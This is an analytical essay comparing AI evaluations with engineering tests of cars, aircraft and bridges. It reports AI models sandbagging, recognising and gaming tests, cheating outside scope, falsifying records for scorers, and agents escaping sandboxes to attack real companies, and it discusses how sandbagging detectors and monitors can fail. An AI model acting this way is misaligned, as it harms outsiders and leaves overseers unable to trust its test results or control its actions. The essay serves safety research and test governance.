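A wing on a test rig bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. But some engineered products contain software that responds to test conditions, and engineers have had to change their tests to account for it. AI models are harder to test because they can respond to a test's purpose as well as its physical conditions.

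### Cars and wings that respond

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable analysers to the exhausts of two Volkswagen diesel cars and drove them on public roads. The cars emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only during testing. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

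The European Union responded by adding a road test, which new types of car have had to pass since 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, because traffic, weather and portable instruments make road measurements less exact. Regulators gave up some precision for a test that was harder for software to recognise. The test assumes that the car can't detect the analyser on its exhaust. It also assumes that measuring a product in ordinary use does little harm, which is true of driving one car for an afternoon but not of letting an AI agent break into a real company.

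Some aircraft have software that changes the load on the structure. When a gust hits, a load alleviation system moves control surfaces to reduce the bending of the wing, which lets designers make the wing lighter. If the system fails, the wing bears the gust's full load. *K25.1 General* (2005), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, requires manufacturers to show that the structure is strong enough both with the system working and with it failed. The American regulator, the FAA, applied similar conditions to individual aircraft for more than twenty years and made them a general rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

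With the system failed, the required factor of safety depends on how likely the aircraft is to be flying in that state:

Q = failures per flight hour × average hours spent in the failed state

If Q, the probability that the system is in its failed state, is 1 in 100,000 or more, the usual safety factor of 1.5 applies. As Q falls to 1 in a billion, the factor falls to 1.0, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the worst gust puts 100 tonnes on a wing with the system working and 120 tonnes with it failed. The working case requires a strength of 150 tonnes. A wing that strong has a factor of 1.25 when the system fails, which the rule allows if Q is no more than 1 in 10 million. A system that fails once in 10 million hours meets that limit if the failed state lasts an hour on average. If failures stay hidden for 100 hours, they have to be a hundred times rarer.

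Manufacturers must also check that the system doesn't start to behave differently just beyond the limit load. If a failure leaves a safety factor below 1.25, the crew must get a warning. The FAA assumes that any single failure can happen, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be.

This remedy assumes that engineers can list the ways the system fails, estimate the probability of each, and work out how the structure behaves without the system. Nobody can do this for a model's ability to recognise a test.

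### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They used the answers to give each transcript a score. A model's result is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always did best. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had the highest result, so today's models can probably do better.

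A score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes. If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model that recognizes 80% of tests will also mistake about 19% of real conversations for tests. Tests are a tiny share of what a released model handles, so most of the conversations it takes for tests would be real. A model that behaved differently whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave differently with many real users.

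Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because their questions raise the possibility of a test. The figures are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Writing style also affects the result. Every model they tried rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a model may partly be recognising who wrote the text.

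Researchers search models' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test without being prompted to consider it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous tasks for robots, found such signs in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

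Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but the same gap would also appear if the most blatant hazards were both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. Experiments cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) are better evidence that suspicion changes behaviour. When researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. The effect doesn't always go in the same direction, though. In one *SayDo* episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then guessed that it was expected to do the task, and went ahead.

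Reading a model's reasoning also misses anything the model doesn't write down. The developer of a model called Beam compares how often the model mentions tests during evaluations and in real traffic, and takes a higher rate in an evaluation as a sign that the evaluation looks contrived. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the rates in most of its safety tests were similar to those in real traffic, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. One research group trained a model to add optional labels to its code only during evaluations. When the labels appear but the reasoning doesn't mention a test, the researchers know that the model has recognised the test without saying so.

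### Scoring low on purpose

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging would undermine any argument that a model is safe because it scored low. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) says a sandbagging model looks weakest "at exactly the moment someone checks".

Clinical psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score close to chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right on average, and 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

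When told to underperform, the small models tended to favour an answer in a particular position, and their scores didn't fall below chance. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25 out of 100, the same as one that knows nothing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) therefore shuffled the options and looked directly for a favoured position, which stays the same when the right answer moves. This can catch a clumsy sandbagger, but the paper concedes that a more sophisticated model could imitate both a weaker model's score and its spread of answers.

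Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of deception in the model's activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work and reports that probes behave differently from model to model and are less reliable on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Evaluators can also add random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that the noise has disrupted something that was suppressing the model's performance.

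To judge any of these methods, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection* trains models to do badly at school mathematics problems when a marker appears in the prompt, and measures their true ability by leaving the marker out. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model the same harmless questions twice, once plain and once with a note calling them a dangerous capability evaluation. A gap between the two scores would reveal sandbagging, much as the gap between road and laboratory emissions exposed Volkswagen. Evaluators could easily run such paired tests on real models. But a model that recognized both versions as tests might hold back equally on each, leaving no gap between the scores.

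Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform, though *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work from 2024 in which some leading models underperformed without being told to. A detector that works on models made to underperform may miss one that learned to hold back in some other way. Evaluators can use these methods to catch some sandbagging, but they can't yet treat finding none as proof that a model did its best.

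### Cheating to score high

Models also distort tests in the other direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity exercises with a defined scope and rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke a rule to reach its goal by a shortcut. All five models it tested tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

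| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because the automated monitor that read the runs may have missed some attempts. AISI saw no clear rise or fall in the rates as capability increased, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. In the most striking case, a faulty set-up had made an exercise impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, but AISI's security kept it out.

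Asking the models about their cheating afterwards didn't work well. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But this check depends on an accurate record, and METR found that agents in OpenAI's July evaluation tried to falsify the record they believed their scorer would read.

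A score can therefore be too low because the model held back or too high because it cheated, so evaluators can't correct for both by adding a margin in one direction.

### Taking the real internet for a test

In several of the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. To find out why, Anthropic restarted its models from points in the incident records, changed the evidence they saw and compared what they did next. This method, called resampling, doesn't depend on a model's own explanation of its behaviour.

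Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. Anthropic sees this gap as a sign of the biased reasoning it found in the incidents.

At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet made it abandon the plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated server to use instead.

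When a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% after one more turn of the model's own work and to 40% after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mainly because it has already started.

The other models responded to different things. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a mistaken belief about permission. It already knew that its target was a real company, so further proof made no difference, and it engaged with the company's site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut that rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read the site. A direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

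The internal research model, which stopped in the real incident when it recognised a company's name, did so in only 5.5% of replays of up to ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the stretches aren't independent, it might never stop. But when Anthropic offered the same model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. Once it had begun reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

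Training may have encouraged models to mistake real settings for simulations. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In a small share of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was fake, and the website was in fact fake.

These experiments start midway through a record that already contains bad behaviour, so the model may simply be continuing the pattern. Other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

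### The same situation, simulated

To avoid starting from a bad record, Anthropic also built new capture-the-flag tasks on a simulated internet, with the only solution outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, 82% of the time. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these as rates for ordinary use. Another model generated the environment during the test and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often a real task is impossible in this way. In every harmful run, the tested model had correctly concluded that something around it was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it believed the systems were real but the people were bots or actors.

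AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the model's stated beliefs explain what it does. The researchers took the record of Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a public project, up to just before the model submitted the code. They rewrote the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue on simulated systems or asked it directly about the attack.

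After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the models.

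The exception was Opus 5.5, which never attacked. But its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment, and AISI thinks this may explain part of the improvement. The result may therefore be a less reliable guide to how the model behaves outside tests, as Volkswagen's laboratory results were a poor guide to its cars' emissions on the road.

The results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 help explain why evaluation awareness seems to make models safer in some studies and more dangerous in others. A model that suspects someone is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt. Evaluators who record only that a model mentioned a test will confuse these two cases, so they should also record which one the model suspected.

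### Realistic tests and obviously artificial ones

The more realistic a test is, the better its results predict how the model will behave in real use, but if the realism comes from using live systems and real people, the test can harm them. An obviously artificial test is safer as long as its sandbox holds, but it may lead the model to hold back, or to act recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake. If the sandbox leaks, those reckless actions affect real people.

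The dilemma is less severe if evaluators measure ability and conduct separately. People in a hacking competition can show their full skill even though they know it is a competition. An ability test can likewise be openly artificial and run on a sealed network, provided evaluators check for sandbagging. A conduct test needs the model to treat the consequences as real, but it doesn't need real victims. In the AISI and Anthropic replications, another model generated every response that appeared to come from the internet.

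That kind of realism is getting harder to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between awareness that comes from a flawed simulation and awareness that comes from the task itself. Making the simulation more realistic helps with the first kind, but it won't disguise a task such as attacking a power station.

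Developers can test a new model on ordinary conversations by replaying the opening of real ones, with identifying details removed, and letting the model continue. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that three measures of GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in such replays were within 2.6 times their rates in real traffic, much closer than in traditional tests. This is the closest AI developers have to a road test, and it doesn't expose anyone to the model's replies. It is less useful for dangerous capabilities because few real conversations contain the task evaluators want to measure.

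Researchers have also tried to suppress evaluation awareness by altering a model's internal activity, which resembles testing an aircraft with its load alleviation switched off. *EvalDetectBench* cites several experiments in which such alterations changed how safely a model behaved. But while an engineer knows what the disabled system would have done, evaluators can't be sure that they have suppressed all the awareness or left the model's other abilities intact.

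### Clear limits and a way out

Telling a model plainly what it may do takes much less effort. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) measured the effect in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. The instructions already listed the networks in scope, but in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49.

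This is a large improvement for one sentence, and evaluators should always include that sentence. But 4 in 49 is about 8%, the same share of runs that went out of bounds in AISI's real incident. Under the aviation rules, manufacturers get no reduction in the factor of safety for a system that fails more than once in 1,000 flight hours. A run with an 8% failure rate would have to last more than 80 hours to meet that limit. By the same standard, evaluators should not rely on the model's obedience when they design a sandbox, even if the true failure rate over a wider range of tasks is several times lower.

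The position of the instruction probably matters too. Since Anthropic's reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, evaluators could repeat the scope instruction throughout a long run. Nobody appears to have tested whether a reminder would stop working after hundreds of repetitions.

Souly and colleagues also found an easily fixed fault in the test software's standard reply. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The software always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Such replies are common in automated tests. Evaluators could instead use a reply that refuses any request to go beyond the scope, or pause the run until a person answers. They could also give every agent a working command for abandoning an impossible task, since the research model readily used one.

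Evaluators should be careful about telling a model that its surroundings are real when they aren't. A flat statement that its surroundings were real was the only evidence that reliably stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. If models learn that testers routinely say this in simulations, the statement may stop working when it is true.

When a model misbehaves and says it knew the situation was fake, evaluators have to decide whether the result counts. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a fault, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. This will overstate the danger from models that can reliably tell tests from real use. But the resampling shows that a model can be confident and wrong about whether a situation is fake, and evaluators have no dependable way to tell which models would be right. The FAA similarly refuses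 to let manufacturers dismiss a single failure as too improbable to consider.

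## Deciding whether a test is worth its risk

Even a test with clear limits and a strong sandbox carries some risk, so someone has to decide whether the result is likely to justify that risk. Bridge engineers can write that decision as an inequality.

### When a proof test pays

A proof test is worthwhile if

expected loss avoided in service > cost of the test + chance of a break during the test × loss from that break

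In the earlier example, a proof load of 80 had a 9.1% chance of breaking the bridge, and surviving it cut the chance of failure in service from 0.0028 to 0.00006, a reduction of about 0.0027. Ignoring the cost of the trucks and staff, the test pays if

0.0027 × loss from a collapse in service > 0.091 × loss from a break under test

The test is therefore worth its risk only if a collapse in service would do more than about 34 times as much harm as a break under test. Breaking 34 empty bridges to prevent one collapse may be worthwhile if the collapse would happen under rush-hour traffic, but not if the bridge carries a farm track.

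A load of 60 breaks far fewer bridges, and about three in ten of those would have collapsed anyway, so it pays once a collapse costs about 3.3 times as much as a break. Raising the load from 60 to 80 pays only if the ratio is above about 56. Engineers should therefore compare a heavy test with a lighter one, and not only with no test. The best load is the one at which

chance that the service load exceeds it = loss from a break under test / loss from a collapse in service

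If a collapse in service is 100 times as bad as a break during the test, the best test load in this example is about 73, which service loads have a 1% chance of exceeding.

If losing a bridge during a test is as bad as losing it in service, no proof load is worth applying. Each bridge that breaks under test is a certain loss, and without the test it would have caused at most one equal loss later.

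In *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests*, Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to a hypothetical bridge tested in the 85th year of a 100-year life. They assumed the test cost 0.1% of the bridge's price and compared loads from half to twice the characteristic live load, a high estimate of the heaviest traffic in a year. As the load rose, the total expected cost fell until the risk of the test outweighed the risk it removed. Testing at the best load, 1.2 times the characteristic load, cut the estimated annual chance of failure from about 1 in 780 to about 1 in 10 million.

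The more precise of two monitoring systems gave the higher expected benefit, even though it cost twice as much as the other. Its cost was still only 0.01% of the price of the bridge. With this system, the best rule was to go on to a heavier load unless the bridge responded at least 1.58 times as strongly as predicted; with the cheaper system, the limit was 1.54. Either rule would stop only about one test in 100.

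These figures are illustrative. Kapoor and colleagues expect the best load to be higher when engineers don't know the bridge's strength, which is often why they test. They also set the loss from any failure, in the test or in service, at the cost of building the bridge. Equal losses should make the test worthless, but it comes out worthwhile in their model because they add up the chance of failure in each remaining year, so a very weak bridge can count as collapsing more than once. On the other hand, they leave out deaths, which would make a collapse in service much worse than a break on a closed road.

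### When a test can do the same harm as misuse

Closing the road during a bridge test keeps the losses small if the bridge fails. An AI test without good containment lacks this protection. If an agent steals a company's passwords during an evaluation, the company is about as badly off as if a criminal had used the released model to steal them, so the ratio of the two losses may be close to one.

That ratio would rule out proof loading a bridge, but not testing a model. Testers can discover a model's dangerous ability on a sealed network without hurting anyone, whereas they learn that a bridge is too weak when it breaks. A released model can also be misused many times, so one test that leads a developer to add safeguards may prevent many break-ins.

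Evaluators still need to compare a risky test with the safest one that would answer the same question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a test on a sealed network would reveal the ability 70% of the time, and a test with internet access 80% of the time. Internet access therefore raises the chance of discovering the ability by 3 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the chance of the model breaking into a real company from 0.1% to 10%. If all break-ins do equal harm, internet access is worthwhile only if missing the ability would lead to more than about 3.3 break-ins, on average, after release.

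Nobody has good values for these quantities. The number of break-ins after a missed ability depends on the safeguards, on who can use the model and on whether its weights are public. But rough estimates would have raised doubts about some of the tests in the summer of 2026. AISI gave its agents internet access in an exercise that compared two simulated networks, and the results were unlikely to determine whether anybody released a model. Most of the agents in OpenAI's incident ran on a model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI could still learn something about its internal use of the model and about later models, but the test could prevent less harm than one run just before a public launch.

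Adding up losses also doesn't show who bears them. A bridge owner chooses the test, pays if the bridge breaks and benefits if it survives. OpenAI chose its test, but its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured had not agreed to take part in the test.

Engineers keep bystanders just as far from a pressure test no matter how useful the result would be. Evaluators could likewise set a limit on the risk to outsiders first, and weigh downsides against benefits only for tests within that limit. Outsiders benefit from testing too, since an untested model might later attack them, so a very strict limit could leave them worse off. This is the best objection to the approach, and it is a reason to accept some risk. But the people who want to run a test will always find this argument attractive, so they shouldn't be the only ones to judge it.

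### What stays unknown without the test

Cancelling a test avoids harm only if the developer also holds back the model or restricts it as though it had the dangerous ability. Otherwise, customers and attackers will find out what it can do by using it on real systems, perhaps with nobody keeping records.

Stronger models are more important to test than their predecessors, but testing them badly is also more dangerous. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra's possible "critical" rating and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk.

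Weeks after the break-ins, the White House encouraged more testing by finalising a voluntary framework for evaluating the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In Britain, outside testing may decrease. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. AISI would then have to rely on the developers' own results or test models after release, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release them.

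### How engineers authorise a hazardous test

Several people can usually stop a hazardous engineering test before it runs. Engineers first do a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt somebody, what could set it off and which barrier should prevent it. The result determines who must approve the test. NIST's energy limits make this partly automatic, because a vessel above the top limit goes to a committee whether or not its engineers consider it dangerous. Such a rule helps prevent misclassifications like the one before the Apollo 1 fire.

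Shortly before a major test, organisations such as NASA hold a readiness review. Reviewers check that the equipment matches the plan, the instruments work, the emergency team is in place and known problems have been resolved. They can postpone the test, which is hard for the test team to do once the equipment is set up and everyone is waiting for a result.

ASME's rules for pressure vessels require an independent witness at the final pressure test. This is an authorised inspector, who usually works for an insurer or another outside agency. The manufacturer can't stamp the vessel as meeting the code without the inspector's approval.

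Finally, one named person runs the test, ordering each increase in load and deciding whether to continue after a bad reading, as the licensed design professional does under the American Concrete Institute's rules. On a well-run site, anyone may stop the test, but only the person in charge may restart it.

### Pauses and new rules after the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The work also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk.

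Requiring staff to justify internet access is much like SLAC's rule that mechanics use water unless a manager approves gas. Such a rule will work best if the person who approves an exception isn't also waiting for the test result.

Anthropic also paused its outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

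| Practice | Nearest engineering equivalent |
|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself | Testing with water |
| Verify the configuration before every evaluation | Checking the valves before filling a vessel |
| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision | Proof loading the test rig |
| Confirm that each task is solvable in principle | None, since a beam doesn't look for another way to carry the load |
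| State the scope as instructions, not as claims about the environment | Marking out the test area |
| Monitor each run and end it if the agent leaves the scope | Stop criteria |

A readiness review would check most of this, and any one of several items could have prevented Anthropic's own incidents. The main weakness is that testers mostly check their own preparations. Anthropic takes part in the decision only if an outside evaluator wants internet access for an unreleased model. They then work out together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, but it doesn't require an outsider to confirm this before a test.

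Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a structure fitted with strain gauges, a model in training could learn to evade its monitor, so Anthropic modified the monitor for training so that models would have no incentive to do this.

OpenAI has concentrated on how to stop a test, after its staff let one continue in June. Under its new plan, it will define severity levels and the response each requires, and decide who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. Trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding.

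OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it recognises the danger, and the people alerted in June did not.

Clear decision rights would bring OpenAI closer to having one person in charge. OpenAI could go further by recording who is in charge of each hazardous test before its first run. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have reviewed the repairs, but that is different from deciding whether a particular test should go ahead.

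The closest official guidance to a hazard analysis is *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, published on 12 November. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of AI cyber capabilities. It advises them to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, to give the agent only short-lived passwords that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also advises them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

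Rehearsing the shutdown is good advice, since OpenAI missed a version of its research model in its July shutdown. The directorate also says senior leaders should authorise tests, which suits a test that could harm outsiders. But this is guidance, and it covers only cyber tests.

None of these measures gives testers a common trigger for outside review. Anyone can calculate a pressure vessel's stored energy, but each AI organisation mostly decides for itself which of its tests are high-risk. Until somebody finds a better measure, testers could use a crude rule, such as sending a test to reviewers outside the team if it combines reduced safeguards, an agent that can run code, and any service with a route to the internet. All three of the summer's evaluations would have gone to outside review under this rule, provided that someone had checked what the package server and Irregular's network could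 reach.

### Investigators and witnesses

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, METR had documented 44 cases, including sandbox escapes and made-up results, in which agents at major AI companies acted against their users' intentions.

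METR says that finding the causes requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also need to retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

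That is the work of an accident investigator, who can help prevent the next incident but arrives too late to prevent this one. Anthropic has since moved a little closer to having a witness. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

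People with that much access may learn of a dangerous test while the company is still planning it. Publication also gives METR some influence, because a company won't want to explain why it ignored a warning. But a pressure-vessel inspector can keep a vessel out of use by withholding approval. An evaluator would have similar power if the company agreed not to start certain tests without the evaluator's signature.

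Outside testers add risk, since each one is another organisation that has to secure a powerful model. Anthropic's incidents happened in an environment that another company had built. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and matched kinds of access with the risks they create. A witness who inspects the sandbox, watches the monitors and can call a halt needs less access than a tester, because they don't need a copy of the model or the ability to run it.

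### Who answers for harm done in a test

In October, the European Commission's AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The office sent formal requests for information after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

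*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That appears to favour OpenAI, whose research model was never meant for sale, but some of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when an agent escapes, because the Act's definition seems to be written for deliberate trials.

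The exemption makes most sense for work whose effects stay in the laboratory. If an agent breaks into another company, that company has the same interest in protection as the victim of a released model. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial tests, so if the exemption covered the summer's incidents, the EU would be requiring dangerous tests without regulating the harm they cause.

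A good argument against heavy fines is that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible. If disclosure leads straight to punishment, the next company may investigate less thoroughly or say less. In the US, the FAA partly addresses this problem in aviation by usually waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential NASA scheme, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could similarly reduce fines for testers who report quickly and open their records.

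A test that the Act exempts must still comply with other laws, but a victim seeking compensation may find it hard to prove negligence or intent when an agent has acted against its instructions. American courts generally make people who use explosives pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. If evaluators were liable in the same way when they tested agents with reduced safeguards, they would have to count harm to outsiders as a cost of the test. A sealed test would then cost less to insure than one with an open connection. Small non-profit evaluators might not be able to afford the insurance, so developers that rely on their results would probably have to pay for it.
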